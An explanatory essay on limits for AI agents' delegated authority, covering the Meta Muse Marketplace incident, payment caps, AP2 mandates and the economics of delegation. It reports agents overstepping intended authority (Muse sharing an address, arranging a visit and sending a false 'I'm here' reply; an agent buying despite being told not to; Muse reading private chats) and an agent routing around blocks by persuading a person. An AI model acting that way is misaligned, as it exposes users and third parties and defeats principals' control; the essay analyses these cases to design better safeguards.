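# Where an AI system's authority should end: spending caps, approval rules and principled limits on delegated decisions

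## What is the difference between limiting an AI agent and deciding what it may decide?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and acts in the world through tools, accounts or other software. For example, it can book a flight instead of just answering a question about flights, as a chatbot would. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A principal delegates a task by giving the agent authority to decide within stated limits, while remaining answerable for the result. People and companies now let AI agents buy, negotiate, send, delete and approve on their behalf, so they have to settle which decisions the agents may make alone.

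People can limit an AI agent's authority by configuring a setting, such as a spending cap that requires a human to approve larger purchases. They can also reason about the decision itself, asking how bad the worst outcome would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it would affect people who never agreed to the arrangement. People can easily mistake a setting for a reasoned limit, and that mistake was central to a small sale in Toronto in September 2026.

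### The keyboard sale

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. Muse can browse the web, fill out forms, make purchases and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app (Kanchwala, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*). Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, let it run his listings on Facebook Marketplace for a day. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig". He was selling a small computer keyboard for a reported C$15.

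Muse accepted a buyer's low offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without asking Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times, but Robb was out. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told the buyer "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 the buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. These times come from Muse's message to Robb, who posted a screenshot of it. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the message. By the time it sent that message, Muse had also apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and suggested rearranging the pickup. Robb told it not to make any more such appointments without asking him first.

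EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) explained some weeks later what had happened. Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so that replies could go out without a new prompt each time. He assumed Muse would prompt him again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the standing permission covered a reply template that included the address.

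In Meta's first, general response, David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote that the company had looked into similar reports before and had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and correctly asking for permission. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that this left open whether Muse had overstepped its permissions in Robb's case or acted on authorisation it already had. After Meta's review, Singleton said there had been "no breach of privacy controls".

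Robb and Meta no longer seem to disagree much about the events, though accounts of the timing differ. Landymore (2026), in *Man Says Meta's Muse AI Gave His Home Address Out to Strangers*, reports that Robb learned of the visit only after the buyer had left, but Robb later said that Muse first asked him a question after the buyer had arrived. Either way, the question came too late. They still disagree about what Robb agreed to when he pressed "Allow Always". Meta's view is that he allowed Marketplace replies, which is what Muse sent. Robb's view is that permission to answer inquiries did not include approval for a stranger to come to his building. Meta has a point, since a seller who fills in a pickup location presumably expects some buyer to see it eventually. But the location did not specify a pickup time, and nobody had established that Robb would be at home.

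No plausible money limit would have stopped this. A spending cap only limits outgoing payments, and this was a sale. Robb could have set an approval threshold, a value above which a sale waits for his consent, but hardly anyone would set one below C$15. A minimum price might have turned away this buyer, whose offer was low, but the next buyer to meet it would have received the same address.

### Ability, access, permission and authority

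Press coverage of the sale tended to run together four things that are worth keeping apart.

Ability is what the software can technically do. Muse can read a message, haggle, and write a reply that passes for its owner's. Access is what the principal has connected it to, such as accounts, data or a payment card. Katie Paul, reporting on the launch, wrote that users could choose which apps Muse could reach, including those for email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home. Permission is a setting that lets some type of action go ahead. A user can limit a Muse permission to a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Authority is the right to make a decision that binds the principal. A permission setting is supposed to record how much authority the principal meant to give, but it can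 be inaccurate.

On the evening of the sale, Muse had the ability to strike a deal, access to the inbox and the address, and permission to send replies. If Robb's account of his own intentions is right, it did not have the authority to accept an offer or invite anyone over. Nothing in the software showed that this authority was missing, because the software holds no record of authority apart from the permission.

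There are other cases in which an agent has one of the four without another. In November 2026, Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, relayed a Reuters report on internal posts in which Meta staff described Muse reading Signal chats and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. An agent needs access to read a private chat, but having access doesn't mean anybody wanted the chat read. An agent can also have authority without access, as when a traveller tells it to book a train but forgets to connect a card. Such cases rarely make the news because the only result is that the train isn't booked.

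Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an AI agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", and that both the help and the risk depend on which keys you hand over. The comparison is good, though in Robb's case the list caused more trouble than the keys. Someone selling a keyboard for collection has to tell a buyer where to come, so the job required the access Robb had given. But his understanding of what the agent was supposed to do didn't match Muse's settings.

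Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, warns that when a user switches on automatic replies, the agent may treat this as permission to give out private details or promise a meeting in person. His advice is mostly about access and permission. He suggests that users connect fewer accounts, require approval before the agent sends, buys or deletes anything sensitive, and meet buyers somewhere public. These steps reduce the damage a misunderstanding can do, but users still have to work out which decisions they want to keep.

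*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction where the stakes are far larger, separating what a system can do from what it is permitted to do. It also argues that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Robb kept his decision rights in that sense and used them the same night, when he told Muse to stop agreeing to pickups. But he could not use them at 9:15, because he did not know there was anything to decide.

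The word "agent" also causes some confusion because it is much older than the software. In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for a principal, such as a manager running a firm for its shareholders or a contractor rebuilding a kitchen. The agent knows things the principal cannot see and may want something different, which is the standard difficulty with delegation. A machine that acts for someone fits this definition as well as a manager does. Lawyers use the word for a delegate who can bind the principal in dealings with others, as an estate agent or a purchasing clerk may. The law built its rules around people and companies, and how far they extend to software is unsettled, but the problem they address is the same whether a person, a company or a machine is acting.

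The law distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has granted, from apparent authority, which an outsider may reasonably infer from the principal's behavior. The two can differ, and the outsider can usually see only the second. The buyer in Toronto had messages from Robb's account and no reason to doubt them. "He did exactly what 'I' told him to do," Robb wrote in the post that Landymore quoted. What Robb might owe the buyer for the wasted trip is a separate matter.

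### Settings and reasons

An operational limit is a setting, such as a cap, an allowlist or a rate limit, that software can check without judgement. A household might let a shopping agent spend up to $50 an order, or let an agent message only the people on an approved list. The software compares two numbers in the first case and looks up a name in the second. The result doesn't depend on how the request is worded or what the agent has concluded about its merits. "Allow Always" is also an operational limit, because the software only checks whether a type of action is switched on.

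A principled boundary is a limit based on a reason why a decision should or should not be delegated. Someone might let an agent tidy a photo library but forbid it to erase any picture that has no other copy, because nobody could recover it. A parent might let an agent organise a birthday party but not give the venue the other families' phone numbers, because those families never agreed to it. Neither case has a number to compare, so a person or a piece of software has to judge whether a second copy exists or whether a message reveals something about another family, and that judgement can be wrong. But the reason also covers situations that the rule's author never thought of. If the venue asks for home addresses instead of phone numbers, the parent's reason still applies, while a rule that mentioned only phone numbers would allow the agent to share the addresses.

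Three criteria do most of the work in drawing such boundaries:

- A risk class is a group of decisions treated alike because their worst plausible outcomes are similar in severity.
- Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost the effects of an action can be undone.
- Third-party exposure is the harm a decision can do to people who are neither the principal nor party to the delegation.

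In the keyboard case, a clumsy answer to "is this still available?" loses the seller a sale. Sending a stranger to someone's home at night is in a different risk class, and how bad it could get depends on who lives there. The technology writer Ray Wong, whom Kanchwala cited, said it would be far worse for a woman living alone. The pickup was also hard to reverse, because although Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, no one can make the buyer forget the address. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto similarly told Sataua that a user can later withdraw an agent's access to data, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. And the person who stood outside for some twenty minutes had no part in Robb's experiment. On any of these three criteria, the pickup was Robb's decision to make, whatever the keyboard's price. Sood drew much the same line out of ordinary caution,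 and was content to let an agent negotiate within a set price range but not decide when somebody comes to the door.

### A limit can hold and still be in the wrong place

If Meta's finding is correct, the control worked, because Muse sent only Marketplace messages that its setting allowed. Robb's complaint still stands, because he objects to what the setting allowed. An engineer can check whether a limit was enforced by comparing the agent's log with its settings. But a log with no violations doesn't show whether the limit was set in the right place, so someone also has to compare the settings with what could go wrong.

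The line seems to fall where it does because Muse's permissions depend on the channel an action uses. Meta describes separate checks for some steps, including sending email and making purchases, according to EconoTimes. Robb's standing permission had already cleared Marketplace replies. But a reply can be an answer, an acceptance or an invitation, and all three go through the same inbox. Designers still have a decent reason to sort by channel, because software can immediately identify which app a message is leaving from, while determining whether the message commits the user to something is harder.

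Meta could not simply have made Muse ask about every message either. Its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which makes the prompts a weaker safeguard. So Meta designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to let previously authorised, lower-risk ones proceed. This is a principled boundary, at least in intent, and it is very close to what Robb expected, since he assumed that a visit to his home would count as sensitive. But in practice, Muse's "Allow Always" setting treated the visit as a message like any other.

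Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer. A clearer prompt might well have led him to choose differently, since it would have told him what the limit was, but it would not have changed the limit. The instruction he typed to Muse that night, no pickups without checking first, sets the limit he wanted all along. But he gave it in a chat, so it protects him only as long as the model keeps following it. A setting that held back any message containing his address until he approved it would have set the right limit and been enforceable, because software can search a message for a street address without exercising any judgement.

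## How do spending caps and approval thresholds work?

A principal who lets an agent shop can cap its spending, restrict it to named sellers, or require it to get consent before buying. Enforcing these limits takes several parties, since the agent's maker, a card network, a payment processor and the seller may each check some of them.

### One purchase, approved on the spot

In June 2026, Visa announced that it was building its payment network into ChatGPT. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a user who asks an agent to buy wireless headphones for less than $150 (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*).

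Users would start by choosing settings. Visa described spending limits, required approval steps and lists of approved merchants, but according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, neither Visa nor OpenAI yet knew exactly what users would see. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November, follows a simpler rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase, which amounts to an approval threshold of zero dollars.

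The user adds a card once, and the agent never receives the card number. The agent finds the headphones and prepares the order. The purchase then pauses while the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network waits for this approval before issuing a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. An agent that skipped the approval would therefore be unable to pay at the checkout, unless the user had given it a card some other way.

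The seller's systems then run their own checks. Fraud filters may decline a purchase the user has just approved, because many retailers tuned them to stop automated checkouts (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Some businesses refuse agents altogether. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines said, two days before the Wallet launch, that it would block them from booking tickets.

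Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. If the headphones are defective, the user keeps the card's usual dispute protections, and the seller still handles returns. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would judge disputes over agents' purchases much as it judges others, by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He conceded that both answers might be yes and the purchase might still have gone wrong because "something happened in the middle." Visa is changing the data it captures with each token to try to prevent such cases.

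### The same purchase, approved in advance

The user may not want to be present at checkout, perhaps because the headphones cost $180 today and the agent is waiting for a sale. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers this case. Google announced this open standard in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2 relies on mandates, which are verifiable records of what the principal asked for and allowed. Each mandate is digitally signed so that other parties can detect any later change.

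AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either can be open, which means it lists conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, or closed, which means it authorises one particular purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. For a user who is absent, AP2's *Flow Examples* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* set out roughly these steps:

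1. The agent repeats back what it understands the user to want and drafts open mandates, with conditions such as a maximum price.
2. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, and approves with a fingerprint or similar check. The signed mandates include a cryptographic key belonging to the agent, so a different agent can't use them.
3. When the price drops, the seller signs a statement of the order, and the agent signs closed mandates to match.
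4. The company that holds the user's card details compares the payment with each condition and issues a token only if the payment meets them all. The seller does the same for the goods.
5. The seller and its payment processor send back signed receipts.

If a condition remains unresolved, the seller or the card-holding company can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase personally. A seller can also require this approval when the request is vague, for instance because it doesn't specify a product model.

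The permission can be very narrow. In a sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate lets the agent pay one merchant up to $200 and expires after an hour. The agent closes it with a $199 payment 13 seconds after it was created.

The AP2 specification sets out what compliant software must do, but it doesn't show how widely it has been adopted. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw, but someone outside the protocol has to decide who is right and who bears the loss.

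### Alerts, pauses and refusals

The effect of a number in a settings menu depends on the type of control it sets. An alert notifies someone that the agent has passed the number, a hard limit stops the agent, and an approval threshold holds the action until a human decides.

*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes three parts of a threshold: a measure, such as the value of one transaction; a limit; and an escalation path, which determines who receives the request and what happens if nobody answers. If the software treats silence as consent, a request above the limit goes ahead after a delay, even if nobody has reviewed it.

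Rijo takes an example from the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard for agents that buy advertising. A company plans a $50,000 campaign and authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 per transaction. The agent proposes a $25,000 television purchase. The software holds it, and a human approves it on the condition that the company gets weekly delivery reports instead of one at the end. A hard limit would have refused the purchase, while an alert would have let it go through and notified the company.

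A company can also run the protocol in an audit or advisory mode first to see what its thresholds would block. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but nothing is blocked until the company turns enforcement on. Sellers have to run their own check as well, so a buying agent can't avoid the threshold by failing to ask.

### The approval requirement since 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, argued that users may have to keep some decisions for themselves if there is even a small chance that the agent gets them wrong. For example, it said the user should have to authorise a large, irreversible financial transaction. The paper also suggested giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, as a lighter check that covers more of what the agent does. It added that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier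 to reverse than those that need approval.

In the paper's example of the danger, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

In 2023, requiring approval was advice to the people who built and used agents, which could do little at the time. ChatGPT Wallet now builds approval into the payment, because the card network does not issue a token without it. Shavit and colleagues also imagined that the airline might have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. AP2 now lets sellers do that, though United chose to keep agents out instead.

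The requirement has also become broader. The paper's example was a large, irreversible transaction, while the Wallet requires a scan even to buy a phone case.

The companies don't expect users to keep approving every purchase. OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time period, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Forestell imagined an agent offering to stop checking after a user had approved a thousand purchases. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, thinks the approvals should be dropped, because an agent that needs one for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button", as she writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026).

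She has a point about convenience, and Shavit and colleagues had raised the worry about reflexive approval before Meta's executives did. But once a user approves an instruction instead of each purchase, nobody checks the basket before the order goes through, so the limits in the instruction have to block whatever the user would have rejected.

### What a cap does well

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend, even if the user can't predict what will go wrong. An agent with a total limit of $500 on a card can't spend more than that from the card, whether it misreads the request, believes a dishonest seller or falls under a criminal's control.

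AP2 requires its checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, so a web page that fools the agent can't get a payment past the cap. People can also understand a cap. Most users have some idea how much they could afford to lose on a bad order, but very few could estimate how often a particular model misreads a shopping list. Checking a cap tends to leave a record, too. In the advertising example, the software logs the approval, the approver and the condition.

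Organisations limit what their human staff can spend for similar reasons. A 1994 US law created a "micro-purchase" threshold of $2,500, below which federal officials could buy without competitive quotes. A rule published in August 2025 raised it to $15,000, according to Rijo. The government adjusts the threshold for inflation. Households have no comparable procedure, and someone who sets a cap in an agent's first week may never review it.

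A spending cap limits only the money that moves through the capped account. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent might get around a blocked action by emailing a person and persuading them to do it instead.

### Where the numbers go wrong

A per-purchase limit doesn't cap total spending, which is presumably what the user cares about. With a limit of $500, an agent could make ten purchases of $499 and spend $4,990 without being stopped, yet the software would stop it from buying a single desk for $501. The agent need not be evading the limit, because a request to furnish a flat would naturally lead to many separate orders.

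Subscriptions cause a different problem, because the software checks only the first payment. Suppose the agent signs up for a service at $45 a month with a minimum term of one year. The software compares $45 with the $500 limit and lets the payment through, although the user is now committed to paying $540.

In other cases the amount is acceptable but the purchase is wrong. Wagman imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", Wagman writes, and current payment systems can verify only that the spending was authorised.

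A lower cap wouldn't have helped this family, because the agent could have booked cheaper flights for the same wrong weekend under a $4,000 limit. Requiring approval for each booking might have helped, if the user had noticed the dates on the approval screen.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a smaller failure of the same kind. A user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

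Luitel explains how this could happen. The user may have approved the agent's general access to the shop weeks earlier, and that approval still produces a valid access token. The retailer sees the token and completes the sale. The instruction not to buy never leaves the agent provider's systems, so the retailer cannot enforce it.

### Repairs, and what they leave open

A cumulative cap limits total spending across multiple purchases. AP2's budget condition adds each new payment to the total already spent under the mandate and rejects the payment if the sum exceeds the maximum. With a budget of $1,000, two purchases of $499 go through, for a total of $998, but a third is rejected.

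How much an agent can spend under a cap depends on which payments the software adds together and when the total resets. AP2's budget counts payments under one mandate, so a user who signs two mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has allowed $2,000. If a $1,000 budget resets each calendar month, an agent can spend $2,000 between the evening of the 31st and the morning of the 1st.

Adding payees can also increase the total that a rule allows. Dakota, a payment software vendor, explains in its documentation that without an overall ceiling, each payee under a rule has its own budget. Five payees at $500 each would allow $2,500, and adding a sixth would raise that to $3,000 without anyone changing an amount. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either the amount or the number of payments, before a customer can add a payee.

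A list of approved merchants stops the agent from buying from unknown sellers, and AP2 includes a condition for this. It would not have saved the holiday, because the airline and the hotel could both have been on the list. A list also offers less protection when the approved merchant is a marketplace with thousands of sellers. And the agent can't use a cheaper shop that the user forgot to include.

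Expiry dates address the weakness in the shirt case by limiting how long an old permission can cause trouble. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. An hour may be enough to buy headphones that are in stock, but a user who wants concert tickets as soon as they go on sale may need a mandate that lasts for months. In the subscription case, an expired token can stop the next monthly charge, but the user may still owe the money. To catch that purchase in advance, the software would need the seller to state the full $540 at checkout and would have to compare the cap with that total instead of the first payment.

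Wagman proposes a mandate that states what the money is for. It would record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept or reject, and when the AI must ask first, as in "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2's payment conditions cover amounts, payees, payment methods, dates and repetition, but not purpose. Developers can add new conditions to AP2 if they define the data and the method for checking it.

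Some of what the family wanted could be written as operational limits. If airlines labelled their fares consistently, software could hold any nonrefundable ticket for approval. It could also check the travel dates and the distance from the hotel to the beach. But the user has to think of each limit beforehand, and someone still has to judge whether a hotel meets a wish like "somewhere the children won't be bored." A signature on the mandate can prove that the user wrote those words but, as Wagman points out, not that the agent interpreted them correctly.

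Luitel proposes that the user check the interpretation of their request before the agent starts. For the shirt, the agent's provider would turn the request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and don't give another agent authority to buy. The user would approve these limits and the provider would sign them. The retailer could then have refused the order. This seems a real improvement for requests with a few clear conditions, though a family holiday would require the user to read a much longer list.

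The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the records of the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service, which the buyer of the shirt would need.

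Several purchases may satisfy even a well-written mandate, and Wagman worries about who influences the agent's choice among them. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but if a platform later earned money from sellers, its agent might pick a $149 pair of headphones from a paying seller over a better pair at $90 and still stay within a $150 limit.

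## When is a cap the best limit?

When an agent picks $149 headphones over a better $90 pair, its user faces a problem that economists have studied since the 1970s. The agent knows more than the user about the products available, but it tends to spend more than the user would. A cap is a compromise between making every choice oneself, which wastes the agent's knowledge, and setting no limit, which lets it overspend. The economic theory of delegation shows when no other rule would do better.

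### The delegation problem

Bengt Holmström began this theory in 1977 and published *On The Theory of Delegation* in 1980. In the standard model, a principal needs a number, such as the amount to spend on a work trip. The right number depends on circumstances that only the delegate can see, but the delegate is biased, meaning it prefers a different number. The principal can't pay the delegate for choosing well or fine it for choosing badly. The principal's only control is to announce in advance a delegation set, the actions from which the delegate may choose freely. The delegate then takes the allowed action it most prefers. For software, "prefers" need only mean that it would pick that action.

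A delegation set can have any shape. A single number leaves the delegate no discretion. An interval allows everything between a floor and a ceiling, and a cap is an interval in which only the ceiling matters. A set can also have gaps. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that ask volunteers to choose among fixed shifts, which form a set of separate points. The paper also lists cases where economists have used the model to study intervals and caps, including rules for savers, ceilings on tariffs and limits on government deficits.

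In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) gave conditions under which the principal can do no better than limiting the delegate to a single interval of decisions, and showed that these conditions hold when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

In symbols, let t be the right action, F(t) the probability that the right action is t or lower, and f(t) the density, which measures how common each value of t is. Let y(t) be the delegate's favourite action when t is right. Alonso and Matouschek's condition uses a quantity called the backward bias:

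T(t) = F(t) × [y(t) − average right action in all cases up to t]

The bracket is the delegate's preferred action minus the average right action in the lower cases. If T curves upwards (T″ > 0) throughout the relevant range, the best delegation set is a single interval or a single action, according to the restatement in *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022).

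The condition becomes much simpler when the delegate always wants the same amount too much, so that y(t) = t + b. Differentiating T twice then gives

T″(t) = f(t) + b f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of the density. This can be negative only where the density falls steeply, by more than about 63% over a distance of b. The smaller the bias, the steeper the fall has to be, which is why closer preferences favour an interval. Kleiner (2025), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, derives the same expression by another route and shows that an interval is always best under a constant bias if the density is log-concave. Log-concave densities have a single peak or plateau and tails that thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. The uniform distribution and the bell curve both qualify.

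### The standard case, worked through

Suppose the right action t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The delegate wants t + b, and the principal's loss from an action a is the squared error, (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. For example, if 1 stands for $1,000 and b is 0.1, the right amount to spend on a trip could be anything up to $1,000, and the delegate always wants to spend $100 more than the right amount.

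If the principal sets no limit, the delegate's decision is always off by b, and the loss is b². If the principal doesn't delegate, the best guess is the midpoint, 1/2, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

Now suppose the principal sets a cap, c. When t is below c − b, the delegate's favourite is under the cap, so it takes t + b and the loss is b². This happens with probability c − b. When t is above c − b, the delegate takes c and the loss is (c − t)². Adding up the loss over all values of t gives

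L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The slope of this expression is b² − (1 − c)². It is negative while c is below 1 − b and positive above, so the loss is smallest at c = 1 − b. Substituting that value gives

L = (1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

The formula holds for b up to 1/2. At b = 1/2, the cap is also 1/2 and the delegate always spends exactly that amount, so the principal could just as well choose the amount alone. With a larger bias, the principal should do so. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) states the same solution and calls it classical.

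| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no limit | Loss with no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The best cap equals the average right amount in the cases where it binds. In the trip example, a $900 cap binds whenever the right amount is above $800, and those trips should cost $900 on average. Some of them should cost $950, so the best cap blocks a little spending that would have been right.

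Besides setting a cap, a principal could leave a gap in the allowed amounts, which would push the delegate's spending down in some cases and up in others. Suppose the principal in the trip example allows $400 and $600 but nothing in between. A delegate that wanted $480 now spends $400, which is closer to the right amount of $380. But a delegate that wanted $520 spends $600, which is $180 too much. Over the whole gap the average error is still $100, but the errors now range from nothing to $200, and the average squared error rises from 0.0100 to 0.0133. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) uses this wider spread of errors to explain why a principal who dislikes large mistakes should fill in the gaps.

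### How much the cap achieves

The cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss that the bias causes, which is about 13% when b = 0.1 and a third when b = 0.25. Most of the remaining loss comes from spending below the cap. In the trip example, 0.0080 of the remaining 0.0087 comes from trips that should cost less than $800, on which the delegate overspends by $100 and never reaches the limit. The fact that an agent has never hit its cap is therefore very little evidence about whether it overspends.

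Most of the benefit comes from delegation itself. With b = 0.1, even an unlimited delegate causes less than an eighth of the loss the principal would cause by guessing.

The principal could also ask the delegate for advice and then decide. In the model, this is often worse than delegating, because the principal keeps the formal right to decide but knows too little to use it well. Under Jain and Roy's formulas, the expected loss when b = 0.1 is 0.0308, more than three times the loss under the cap. The delegate has a reason to exaggerate, so the principal can't trust a precise recommendation. At best, the principal can believe the delegate about whether the right amount is above or below $300, and then spends $650 or $150 accordingly. When b reaches 0.25, the principal can't believe anything the delegate says.

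This comparison assumes that the principal cannot check the advice. Someone who can look up hotel prices in a minute is in a better position. It also assumes that a principal who sets a cap will stick to it. Human managers find that difficult when an employee makes a persuasive case for exceeding the cap, but payment software applies it regardless.

The calculation depends on several assumptions about the decision and the delegate:

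- The decision is a single number.
- The principal knows in which direction the delegate leans.
- The delegate knows the right action.
- The harm grows as the capped quantity moves above its right level.

The principal also knows how often each right amount comes up, which in the standard case means knowing that t is uniform.

### Several decisions at once

Suppose the delegate makes two unrelated purchases and wants to overspend by b on each. Kleiner shows that the principal can do better by linking the limits, so that the delegate may spend more on one purchase if it spends less on the other, than by setting the cap that would be best for each purchase alone.

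The gain is clearest when b is 0.5 or more. Separate caps then leave no discretion, and the two purchases together produce an expected loss of 2/12, or about 0.167. If the principal instead sets a combined budget of 1, the delegate spends all of it. Because its bias is the same for both purchases, it has no reason to distort the split, and it gives more to whichever purchase needs more. The loss halves to 1/12 and stays there however large the bias becomes. Another version of the paper, *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), proves that no other rule does better than this budget when the bias is that large.

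With a smaller bias, the best rule has no simple description. The same version proves that the best set is never convex, which rules out both a pair of caps and a single budget. Either can still come close to the best rule, and which one is better depends on the bias. With b = 0.25, the loss is about 0.064 under the best budget and 0.083 under separate caps. Separate caps do slightly better when b = 0.1, with a loss of 0.0173 compared with 0.0182 for the budget.

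Kleiner cites a result by Alex Frankel that the principal's outcome under a shared budget approaches the ideal as the delegate makes more independent decisions. In the uniform case with a large bias, a shared budget for ten purchases reduces the loss per purchase to about 0.0083, which is less than the loss under the best single cap when the bias is only 0.1.

Cumulative budgets like AP2's therefore limit total spending while letting the agent put the money where it is most useful. This advantage can disappear if the agent is biased towards some purchases. An agent whose maker earns a commission only on headphones, for example, could spend too much on headphones and too little on everything else without exceeding the total.

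Negotiation adds a different complication, because the seller also knows things the principal doesn't. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study an organisation that buys through a division that prefers large budgets. The division knows how useful the goods are, the supplier knows what they cost to make, and the organisation can't observe the bargaining. Under some further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation should still use a kind of cap, setting a maximum price for each quantity and letting the division offer any terms below it. For example, an agent buying printer paper might have a limit of $40 for one box and $70 for two.

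### A delegate that leans the wrong way, or doesn't know

A cap does nothing if the delegate tends to spend too little. An agent that always books the cheapest hotel, however far it is from the meeting, needs a minimum spend.

In the standard case, a principal who doesn't know the direction of the bias can add a floor to the cap without increasing the loss. Suppose the principal knows that the bias is 0.1 but not whether it is upwards or downwards. A floor at 0.1 and a cap at 0.9 give the same loss of 0.0087 as before. The floor doesn't affect an upward-leaning delegate, which never chooses less than 0.1, and a downward-leaning delegate never chooses more than the cap allows.

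Tanner examines the case where the principal knows the direction of a delegate's bias but not its size. A principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should still set one cap for everybody. A principal who minds large errors less can do better by letting delegates choose between a moderate range of amounts and a set that allows higher amounts but has a gap in the middle. The less biased delegates choose the set with the gap because it also contains low amounts that they sometimes want. This approach depends on delegates knowing their own bias and choosing accordingly, and there is little reason to expect that of a shopping agent.

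An uninformed delegate is a more serious problem. The standard model assumes that the delegate knows t exactly, and this knowledge is the only reason to delegate. Suppose instead that the delegate confidently acts on a value of t unrelated to the true one. With a bias of 0.1 and a cap at 0.9, the expected loss is about 0.158, nearly twice the 0.0833 that the principal would get by guessing, because the cap limits only the largest amounts and the choices below it are no better than random.

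Ball and Gao (2024) consider a delegate that can find out the right action only with effort. A gap in the permitted choices can give the delegate a reason to look into the matter, because it removes the middling choice the delegate would otherwise make without looking. The gap is unnecessary if the cap is already low enough to exclude that choice. Similarly, a software designer could forbid an agent to book a "probably fine" default before it has checked the calendar. But this works only if the agent can tell that it doesn't know, since an agent that is mistaken about the weekend would see no reason to check.

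### Harm that doesn't follow the number

In the standard case, the loss depends only on how far the amount spent is from the right amount. Many harms depend on something else, including the harm in the family's holiday and the keyboard sale.

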